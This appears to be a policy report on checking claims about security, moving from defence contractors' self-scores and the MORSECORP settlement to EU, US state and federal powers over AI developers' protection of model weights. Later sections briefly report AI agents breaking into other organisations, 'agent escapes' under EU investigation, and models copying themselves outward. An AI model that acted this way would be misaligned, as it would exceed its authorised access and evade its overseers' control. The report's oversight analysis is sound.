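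The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) sets out how to score a firm's compliance. A firm that has implemented every requirement scores 110. It loses 5 points for failing to meet a requirement, such as limiting access to authorised users, whose absence could let an intruder exploit the network or steal information. It loses 3 points where the effect would be limited and 1 where it would be slight or indirect. Forty-four requirements carry deductions of up to 5 points, 14 carry 3 and 51 carry 1, so a firm that meets none of them loses 313 points and scores −203. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, and a firm without one cannot receive a score.

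A firm gets no points for partly meeting a requirement, except on two requirements concerning multifactor login and encryption, and none for a plan to finish the work. But it may count a requirement as met despite an isolated permanent exception, such as an old machine tool that cannot run the required software, if it documents the exception. Two honest assessors could therefore differ by some points, but are very unlikely to differ by hundreds.

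The department puts "Low" confidence in any score that a firm gives itself. It has "Medium" confidence when trained government staff have reviewed the firm's security plan, and "High" when they have also checked the controls, for example by asking for recent scan results or a demonstration. Even at the "High" level, the assessors do not need access to the firm's network, so they do not try to break in. The score is therefore evidence that the controls exist, but not that they would stop an attacker.

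### What the auditors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) examined contractors that held this information on their own networks. Auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more, then dropped 17 because the contract had expired or the firm did not keep such information on its own systems. They found deficiencies at all nine remaining firms, including weak passwords, missing multifactor login, known software flaws not fixed in time, and unprotected removable drives.

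The auditors found deficiencies at all nine contractors they inspected, but this is limited evidence that contractors' self-assessments were inaccurate. The auditors did not choose the nine at random, so the result cannot be generalized to the other 12,000. Even in a random sample, all nine would have deficiencies about one time in 20 if only 72% of contractors had them. The auditors also checked particular controls, not numerical scores, and a firm with one or two faults could still have had a high score. A contractor could also comply at the time by having a plan to implement a requirement it did not yet meet, so a missing control did not by itself make the firm's attestation false.

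The audit produced firmer evidence about the officials who received the attestations. The department's contracting offices had no process for verifying a firm's security before awarding a contract, and did not always know which contractors held the information. By 2023 the DoD Office of Inspector General had completed five such audits, covering 29 contractors, and each found that officials lacked a way to verify compliance. In four of the five, firms were not enforcing multifactor login or strong passwords. Twenty-four recommendations about officials' oversight were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

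### MORSECORP's two scores

One contractor overstated its own security score by more than three-quarters of the scale. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Cambridge, Massachusetts, firm that worked for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104, six points below the maximum. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that MORSECORP had hired the consultant itself and was failing 78% of the requirements.

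MORSECORP did not correct its entry in the government's database until June 2023, 11 months after it learned of the lower score and three months after investigators served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly making false claims for government money. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000 of the settlement.

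MORSECORP admitted the two scores and their dates, so they are better established than the allegations in many settlements. The insurer Health Net and its parent company, Centene, denied the government's allegations when they paid $11,253,400 in February 2025, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. Their case concerned the larger NIST catalogue.

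MORSECORP's admissions do not settle whether it knew in January 2021 that 104 was wrong. It may have lied or scored itself incompetently. It also admitted that until that month it had lacked a consolidated written plan for each of its systems, and the department's method does not allow a score without a plan. From July 2022 it knew the score was wrong, because it had the consultant's figure. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first settlement under the act based on a contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after an outsider gave it a lower one.

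One extreme case cannot show how common such errors are. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts it as the ninth settlement since the Justice Department began its campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021. Nine is few for a department with more than 180,000 active contracts, which could mean either that false scores are rare or that few people report them. A bad score also does not mean that anyone stole information, and Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* notes that the settlement does not indicate any breach of protected information.

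### The move to outside certification

In 2019 the Defense Department announced that it would move away from what it called "self-attestation", but it took five years to write the final rules. An interim rule in 2020 required officials to check that contractors had implemented the security requirements, but it covered only new contracts and those extended after 30 November 2020, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) made outside assessment a condition of many contracts.

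The change was slow largely because of the number of firms involved. By October 2024 government assessors had examined 357 entities, including the Department of Defense's major contractors, while the department estimated that 8,350 medium and large firms would need an assessment by an accredited private company. It expected 135 of these assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth. The four annual estimates add up to 7,512, so the programme would not reach every firm in four years even if it ran on schedule. The department also still accepts self-assessment for the least sensitive information and for some of the middle tier, where it decided that self-assessment was still appropriate.

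### When the checkers fail

Outside checks have also failed, in ways that matter for anyone designing them for AI developers. Mitch and colleagues studied how several American security regimes verify compliance. In the payment card industry, firms that handle card data can use approved scanning tools to look for weaknesses in their networks. When independent researchers evaluated the tools, some did not consistently detect known flaws, and firms with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Such a certificate can be worse than none if it leads an official to stop asking about the firm's security.

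Health regulators at first relied on self-assessment. When they began auditing a sample of firms, they found widespread noncompliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Some of the errors were probably honest, because smaller health care providers had told the government that they found the required risk assessments hard to complete. But in 2024 the health department's inspector general concluded that the audits were too narrow to assess how well firms protected electronic records. The regime covers more than a million organisations, and its investigative staff had shrunk by 30% since 2010 and at one point numbered 60.

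At chemical plants, the operator wrote a security plan to meet 18 broad objectives, and a government regulator judged whether it was good enough. The weakness was in the standard, because the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some plants found it irrelevant. Mitch and colleagues do not report that the regulators approved bad plans. The regulator's legal authority expired in 2023, so it can no longer enforce the rules.

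These cases support the claim by Mitch and colleagues that self-assessments and attestations alone are not enough to ensure compliance. They offer much less evidence about which regime protects best. An inspected firm may comply more fully and still lose its data, and the researchers found too little public information on the regulated firms' security to draw a firm conclusion.

### What carries over to AI developers

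The shortage of inspectors largely disappears when a government has only a handful of companies to watch. It could inspect every frontier developer each year with fewer assessments than the Defense Department planned for the first year of its certification scheme, and the assessors could spend months learning how one company works. Mitch and colleagues also think that having so few firms may allow oversight more closely tailored to each one.

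The failure rate among the nine audited contractors does not apply to AI developers. Many contractors are small firms without security specialists, and their faults included weak passwords and missing multifactor login. Leading AI companies employ large security teams and hold certificates that many of those contractors could not have obtained.

An AI developer that claims to meet RAND's goal for SL3 has a harder question to answer than a contractor does. The contractor has to say whether it has implemented 110 fairly definite requirements, whereas the developer is predicting that attacks by criminal syndicates and its own employees would fail. If contractors can be wrong about whether they enforce strong passwords, a developer can be wrong about that prediction even with excellent staff. A developer that instead listed which of RAND's SL3 controls it operates would be answering a question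 much more like the contractors'.

A standard clause, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), also obliges the contractors to open their facilities, systems and staff to government assessors when necessary. An AI developer that describes its security in a blog post has not agreed to any such inspection. The law used against MORSECORP would not normally apply to the post either, because the post is not a request for government money. The Defense Department had low confidence in its contractors' self-scores even though they came with a fixed scale, a right of inspection and a penalty for lying. Published claims by AI developers usually come with fewer safeguards.

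### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much an official should learn from a claim, an admission and an outside test. Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers meet SL3. Of those 300, 95% claim to meet it. Of the other 700, 60% make the same claim, some dishonestly and some by mistake. The remaining developers all say that they fall short.

That produces 285 true claims to meet SL3 and 420 false ones, so an official who reads such a claim should put the chance that it is true at 285 in 705, or about 40%. Another 280 developers correctly say they fall short, and 15 say so although they meet the standard. An official who reads one of these admissions should put the chance that the developer meets SL3 at 15 in 295, or about 5%.

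Suppose an outside firm tests every developer that claimed to meet SL3. A developer that meets SL3 passes 90% of the time, and one that does not passes 15% of the time. About 257 of the 285 truthful developers pass, along with 63 of the other 420. A developer that made the claim and passed therefore has about an 80% chance of meeting SL3.

| What the official knows | Chance that the developer meets SL3 |
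|---|---|
| Nothing about this developer | 30% |
| It claims to meet SL3 | 40% |
| It admits that it does not | 5% |
| It claims to, and passes the outside test | 80% |
| It claims to, and fails the outside test | 7% |

Most of the rise to 80% comes from the test. If the outside firm tested all 1,000 developers and the official ignored their claims, a pass would still raise the chance from 30% to 72%. But if the test were as unreliable as the worst card scanners may have been, and 60% of the substandard developers passed it, a claim and a pass together would raise the chance only to about 50%. These figures also depend on the testers doing their own work. If they mostly read the developer's documents, they will tend to repeat its mistakes, and their agreement will add little evidence.

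Suppose the official will leave a developer alone only if there is at least a 75% chance that it meets SL3. The chance is 30% before the developer makes any statement and 40% after it claims to meet SL3, so the official should inspect in either case. If the developer admits that it falls short, the official can skip the inspection and require it to fix the problem. An admission can therefore change the official's decision, which a favourable claim usually does not. In this example, a developer that meets SL3 is only 1.6 times as likely to claim it as one that does not, whereas a developer that falls short is eight times as likely to admit it as one that does not.

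This asymmetry depends on how often developers with substandard security claim that it is good. If only 5% did, a claim would raise the chance that a developer's security is good to 89%, and the official could reasonably rely on it. The defence audits suggest that false claims are more common than that when nobody checks, but nobody has measured the rate among AI developers. Admissions can also be mistaken or strategic, so an official who acts on one should let the company show that its security is better than it said.

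### The price of candour

Officials who act on admissions of weak security give companies a reason to stop making them. Suppose a government restricts every developer that admits to falling short, and the share of substandard developers claiming SL3 rises from 60% to 90% as a result. The government would then know less than before. In the imaginary group of 1,000, the number correctly admitting a shortfall would drop from 280 to 70, and a claim of SL3 would raise the chance that a developer meets the standard only from 30% to 31%.

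Anthropic, for example, would have little reason to repeat its admission about sophisticated insiders if a government restricted the company for making it. There are three main replies to this objection, and each depends on the others.

If every developer must file answers to the same security questions, a company cannot escape by saying nothing, and an honest answer no longer singles it out. The scale used for defense contractors also discourages vagueness, since a firm without a written plan gets no score and assessors record it as noncompliant. But compulsory filing does not make the answers true. The contractor MORSECORP, for example, filed a score that was wrong by 246 points.

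The second is liability for false statements, with penalties large enough that lying costs a company more than honesty. A company that would lose $10 million by admitting a weakness, and that expects a one-in-five chance of a false filing being exposed, would gain by lying unless the penalty exceeded $50 million. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million, about 6% of the reported training cost of GPT-4, so penalties on that scale would do little to deter a frontier developer. Rewards for whistleblowers help by raising the chance of exposure, since an engineer at an AI company would often know whether a filing was true.

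Liability for known falsehoods, however, can discourage companies from seeking outside assessments. MORSECORP's position became much harder to defend once a consultant it had hired gave it the lower score, so a cautious company might decide never to hire one. A government can prevent this by making outside assessment compulsory and requiring companies to file the results within, say, 30 days. Companies could then not protect themselves by staying ignorant, nor could they keep a low score to themselves for 11 months, as MORSECORP did.

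The third reply is to give companies time to correct the shortcomings they admit. Under the Defense Department's certification rules, a firm that scores at least 88 points, or 80% of the maximum, can pass conditionally if the rules allow it to postpone the requirements it has not met. It then has 180 days to meet them, and the conditional pass expires unless a second assessment confirms that it has. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in several industries work similarly, requiring a repair plan first and keeping penalties mainly for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

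A company that expects to be given six months to fix a problem has much less reason to hide it than one that expects an immediate ban. An AI developer might need longer, given RAND's timetable for SL3. An official who grants that time should also ask for something the developer can do immediately, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights.

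## Legal powers to demand information, inspection and correction

The defence contractors had to let government assessors in because their contracts required it. An AI developer without such a contract can refuse, so officials who want more than its published statements need statutory powers. The European Union has the most complete set of these powers. American officials have narrower ones, most of which let them punish false statements about security but not require good security.

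### The European duty of adequate protection

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules for these models assumed that five to 15 companies would have to follow them. They also warned, in a statement published with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

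The Act does not define "adequate". Recital 115, part of the preamble that guides the Act's interpretation, lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers a company should consider, and includes securing the weights among the remedies. It does not specify which attackers the protection should stop, so companies might call their protection adequate whether it could stop only amateurs or also criminal syndicates.

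The duty also takes effect later for older models. Companies generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains much of what "adequate" means in practice. Companies may rely on the Code to show that they comply until a European technical standard replaces it. Those that do not follow it must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

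A signatory must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. OpenAI's 2025 public standard did not name any attacker, so it would fall short if the company gave the Commission nothing more. Anthropic's public claims leave out sophisticated insiders. The Code may or may not permit this, because it requires the goal to include "insider threats" but does not specify how capable those insiders are.

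The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also lists measures for protecting unreleased weights. Companies must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, which addresses the RAND experts' concern about forgotten copies. They must set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, encrypt stored weights as appropriate, and review at least every six months who and what may access them. Other measures are background checks, limits on output speed, and isolation of models that might copy themselves to outside systems. A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same goal, and it may phase them in as its models become more capable.

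The Code requires much less outside checking of security than of models. Independent evaluators must test what a model can do unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Independent security reviews are required only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company makes that judgment first. A large developer with a respected security team could therefore follow the Code for years without an outside review of its defences. The Code requires frequent attempts to break through those defences, but the company's own staff can make them.

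Signatories must describe all this to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, though the office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days. The report covers the Security Goal, every security measure, how the measures meet the goal, and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. The office receives it without redactions, except any that national security law requires, so its officials should be able to read the kind of caveats that Anthropic blacked out of its public Risk Report in August. For a company's most capable models, the office normally gets an update at least every six months. The Model Report is still a self-assessment, but unlike most public claims, it covers the attackers a company aims to stop, its security measures and its reasoning.

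### From a question to a fine

The Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. The table shows what each power covers and what an official could do with a vague self-assessment such as "our security is aligned with SL3".

| Power | What it reaches | What the Commission needs first | Use of a vague self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The company's compliance with the whole Act, including cybersecurity | A stated legal basis and purpose | Enough to start; proves no breach |
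| Evaluation of compliance (Article 92) | The same | Insufficient information from a request | Enough to start if the company repeats it in its reply; proves no breach |
| Evaluation of systemic risk (Article 92) | Risks at EU level | No fixed level of concern, though an alert from the scientific panel is the typical trigger | Might help to start; proves no breach |
| Request to comply (Article 93) | Articles 53 and 54 only, which leaves out cybersecurity | A judgement that it is necessary and appropriate | Neither |
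| Request to reduce risk (Article 93) | Systemic risk at EU level | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" | Neither |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The model's availability in the EU | A judgement that it is necessary and appropriate | Neither, in practice |
| Interim measures (2026 regulation) | Suspected breaches of the Act | Urgency and a provisional finding of a breach | Neither |
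| Fine (Article 101) | Breaches of the Act, bad replies, refused access, ignored requests | A finding of intent or negligence, after a hearing | Neither |

Article 91 does not require any suspicion, so the Commission can question a developer that has made a vague security claim or none at all. The developer must reply, and it remains responsible if its lawyers' answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Writing "Aligned with SL3" on a website commits a developer to very little. But if it sends the same phrase to the Commission after officials have asked which attackers it can stop, the reply is arguably incomplete, and the Commission can fine the developer for that without showing that its security is bad.

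If a reply is unsatisfactory, the AI Office may also evaluate the model under Article 92. It must first consult a board of the member states' representatives, and it may then do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers in Articles 91 to 93 as designed to escalate in sequence, but the office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without asking for information first.

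*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company gives its employees. Model evaluations usually test what a model can do, but this access would also suit a security check. For example, an expert with an engineer's account could see whether two-person approval covers every route to the weights. The regulation does not mention penetration tests or visits to buildings, so a developer might contest a demand for either. It also places the duty to give access on the model's provider and does not address a cloud company that owns the machines.

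The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether the expert has had contracts with the developer or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. Developers may object to an appointment. These rules should keep out a firm that was recently paid to advise the company it would inspect. They may also rule out many of the best candidates, since people often learn how to attack an AI developer's systems by working for one.

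Evaluations create a security risk, because every expert with access to the weights becomes another insider. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This stops the company from learning how the evaluation works, but it removes the kind of record Google used to trace Ding's uploads. The regulation requires the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

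### The missing power to order better security

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to protect its model weights better only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The simplest of the article's three powers, to request "appropriate measures to comply", covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The cybersecurity duty is in Article 55. Law-firm summaries often omit the condition about systemic risk. WSGR Data Advisor, for example, lists a power to require "corrective or risk-mitigation measures" without mentioning it.

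The gap matters less than it might, because the Commission can still fine a company for breaching Article 55, and most companies would rather fix a fault than pay repeated fines. A developer can also offer changes during talks with the Commission, and the Commission can make that offer binding. For example, a company policy that two people must approve all access to weights could become a legal obligation in this way.

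The Commission would have to meet fewer formal requirements to restrict or recall a model than to request better protection. Article 93 requires only that a restriction be necessary and appropriate, although the general EU principle of proportionality and the courts would limit its use. But neither a recall nor a ban on release would make the weights harder to steal.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on releasing a model, before it opens formal proceedings. It must provisionally find that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. An outside report that a tester had copied the weights might support such a finding, but a vague sentence on the company's website would not.

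Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. If the company had a one-in-five chance of being caught in a false reply, as in the earlier example, the expected fine would be €120 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, which gives it time to bring a case about a theft that nobody noticed at first.

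### The requests of August 2026

Besides theft by people or AI systems, the Commission's first requests under Article 91 covered safeguards for physical infrastructure, what access outside evaluators get and whether companies act on the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises Euractiv's report. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This fits the AI Office's stated preference for holding informal talks before using formal powers.

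The copyright questions went separately to more than 30 companies, according to Euractiv and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Mondaq article adds that these companies had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026), though it is unclear which questions the Chinese firms received.

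The companies had answered by early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), and about 75 days after news of the requests broke, the AI Office was still analysing the answers. The Commission has not published any finding on whether a developer protects its weights adequately.

The Commission has since turned to the AI agents that broke into other organisations. ECO reports that on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of such incidents, the models involved and which incidents happened in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the approach to October and adds that, according to people familiar with the matter, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only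 that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In this case, officials treated inadequate statements as a reason to ask for more information, but not yet as proof of anything.

Virkkunen also told reporters that companies do report incidents, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture because the companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents do, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. A company with a legal duty to answer truthfully still cannot report what it does not know, including a theft of model weights that it has not detected.

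etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German site Heise, reports that the European Commission is building secure environments for examining advanced models, so that it does not depend only on what companies tell it. These environments would help it find out what a model can do, but they would be much less useful for assessing a developer's defences, which an inspector has to examine where the weights are kept.

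A shortage of staff may slow all of this down. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 AI Office staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. The experts who drafted the Code had recommended 100 in the safety unit alone, and told the Commission to recruit as aggressively as Britain's AI Security Institute. Few of the 40 are likely to specialise in breaking into data centres to test their security.

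### Weights that nobody has released yet

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the dispute about the agent incidents, lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act covers agents that were still being tested. The outcome could decide whether the EU can protect a developer's most valuable weights.

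A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

That approach works poorly for theft. If a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in June, a thief can take the weights at any time from January onwards. If the Commission can act only after release or after harm in Europe, it could not require the developer to fix weak protection in February, and it might gain authority only because of the stolen copy. The Code suggests that the Commission can act earlier, because signatories promise to protect a model along its "entire lifecycle", and Recital 115 uses similar words. But the Code is voluntary, the recital adds "if appropriate",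 and no court has ruled on the question.

An official could reduce the problem by asking about the systems that protect models instead of about particular models. A developer with a model on the European market must already protect that model, and its unreleased model is probably stored on the same servers, with the same approvals required for access. An answer about how the developer protects the released model's weights would therefore reveal a good deal about how it protects the unreleased model's.

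### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not set a minimum level of security, and developers may redact details to protect trade secrets or their defences.

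SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach, so a fairly general paragraph may satisfy it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU's Code and only secondarily on SB 53, so a company that used it in California would probably say more than the state requires.

SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. At the same one-in-five chance of exposure, the expected penalty for a single lie would be at most $200,000, though the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably hurt a developer more.

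A vague self-assessment might lead the attorney general to investigate, since the office can issue subpoenas under general state law. Proving a breach would require evidence that the company did not follow its framework, such as access records showing that an engineer had copied weights without the second approval the framework promised. The duty to follow one's own framework is therefore much easier to enforce against a developer that makes specific promises than against one that promises only "appropriate access controls".

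The reporting rules have a similar weakness. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would not yet have to report it under this rule, although another category of incident might apply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's model and requires developers to publish a framework that covers the security of model weights. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. As in California, a vague claim may attract attention but would not establish a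 violation without evidence of what the company did.

### The federal duty that lasted 15 months

For a short time, the US government could demand this information from every leading developer. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the largest models, using powers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Companies had to report who owned and possessed the models' weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them.

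Officials did not need any prior suspicion to use Executive Order 14110, so vague public claims by a company would not have stopped them. The order set no security standard, so a truthful report of poor security would not have breached it. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made reporting quarterly, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Nobody outside government can say how good the reports were, because the companies submitted them confidentially.

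### Deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices in any industry. It must show that a statement is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, which makes this power better suited than most to cases where a company was honestly mistaken about its security.

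The FTC's case against Zoom, a video-call company, shows the kind of security claim the agency can act on. Zoom had advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". The FTC alleged in 2020 that the company held keys that could let it read customers' meetings and that it used weaker encryption than it promised. Zoom settled and agreed to a security programme that an independent assessor would review every two years. It paid no fine, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking the resulting order.

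A legal claim over a developer's statements about the security of its model weights would be harder to bring. Zoom's customers cared whether anyone could listen to their calls, but a person who uses a chatbot to draft letters is unlikely to choose it because a criminal group could not steal the model. Business customers who build products on a model might care more, and a claim would be easier to bring against a developer that advertised "SL3 security" to sell its service.

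The FTC can compel companies to produce documents before it has evidence of a breach. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an official had confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. A questionable security claim could prompt such a demand, but the investigation does not by itself show that any company misled anyone.

### Securities law and the SolarWinds statement

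Investors also rely on companies' statements about their security. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds, a software company, and its head of security. Hackers linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in the company's product and used it to break into government agencies' networks. The SEC argued that SolarWinds had deceived investors about its defences for years before the attack, partly through a "Security Statement" on its website that described its password rules and access controls.

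In July 2024 a federal judge threw out most of the case. He ruled that the company's upbeat press releases, blog posts and podcasts about its commitment to security were puffery, meaning promotional talk too general for an investor to rely on. He also dismissed the claims about the risk warnings in its official filings. But he let the fraud claim over the Security Statement go ahead, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the company knew its access controls and passwords were much worse than it described. The SEC dropped what was left of the case in November 2025 and cannot bring the same claims again, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

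The judge's distinction would apply to AI developers that sell shares, privately or on an exchange. A vague self-assessment could prompt the SEC to investigate but would probably count as puffery in court. OpenAI's statement that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks is close to this kind of self-assessment. Anthropic's statement that any employee who needs access to weights must get a second person's approval is much closer to SolarWinds' description of its passwords. The SEC could check that statement against the company's records to see whether it was false and whether the company knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to publish only vague statements about its security.

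## Licence conditions, contract terms and restrictions based on security

Officials can write the security conditions for a licence or government contract themselves and turn away a developer that won't accept them, so a developer that prefers vague statements has less control over the wording. The US government made the most detailed attempt to do this for model weights, but abandoned it before anyone had to comply.

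### The export rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued the rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mainly concerned advanced AI chips, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also describes a new control on the weights of some advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) puts the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act.

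Sending such weights abroad normally required a licence. Under the rule archived by AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a developer could avoid one if the recipient was headquartered in one of a listed group of friendly countries, the recipient was not in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, and the weights went into a facility that met the security conditions in three of the rule's paragraphs. The same paragraphs applied to data-centre operators that wanted approval to receive chips without a separate licence each time.

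CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reprints the conditions for authorization. The first paragraph required the controls of FedRAMP High, the federal cloud standard, and nine more from the NIST catalogue, including tests of whether intruders could get past the building's physical barriers. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed guards on patrol day and night, or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.

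The second paragraph contained conditions specific to weights. Operators had to store them on machines that no other organisation used. They had to work out how fast data legitimately needed to leave through each interface and cap it at that rate. If the rate would let someone copy the weights out within six months, the interface could offer only narrow functions, such as answering users' questions. For a two-terabyte model, that restriction would apply to any interface faster than about one megabit per second. But the rule assessed each interface separately, so someone could have copied out the whole file in about 18 days by using ten interfaces that were each just slow enough to avoid the restriction. A better condition would cap their combined rate.

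The third paragraph required operators to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country, and to vet more closely anyone who had worked for a company there. Operators also had to run a programme to detect insider threats.

### Who vouched for what

The rule sensibly allowed for data centres run by several companies, where one firm might own the building, another guard it and a third own the chips. If an applicant for standing approval could not vouch for everything, it had to name the other firms, and BIS could ask it to get written assurances from them. Developers' public statements are rarely this clear about the cloud company's technicians.

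Outside checking was more limited. Each year, a FedRAMP-accredited assessor that had already certified a FedRAMP High provider had to attest to the NIST controls, which any government cloud provider needs. The attestation did not cover the AI-specific conditions, such as dedicated machines and capped output, which matter most for preventing theft of a very large file. The operator was responsible for those and would have vouched for them itself, subject to audits by BIS.

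Operators with standing approval also had to keep records for five years and tell BIS if they stopped meeting any requirement, and BIS could withdraw the approval. A facility that only stored weights under the licence exemption had to meet the three security paragraphs, but the duty to report a shortfall was in a different paragraph. An applicant for standing approval could offer a "credible plan" to meet security standards instead of a record of meeting them. Defence contractors could once comply in a similar way, by having a plan to meet their requirements.

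Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the security paragraphs and until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rest. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department had called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months because the department had not finished repealing it, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO considered the decision not to enforce the rule a rule in its own right under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agencies' rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates the formal repeal to 19 November 2026.

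The 2025 text shows officials how to write a security condition, but not whether such a condition works, because no operator ever had to meet it.

### What export controls require now

The repeal removed both the control on weights and the standing approval for data centres. The rule that replaced them concerns who uses American chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, wherever it is, that rents significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says officials will decide applications under the data-centre control case by case. These requirements do not depend on how well a data centre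 guards the models stored there.

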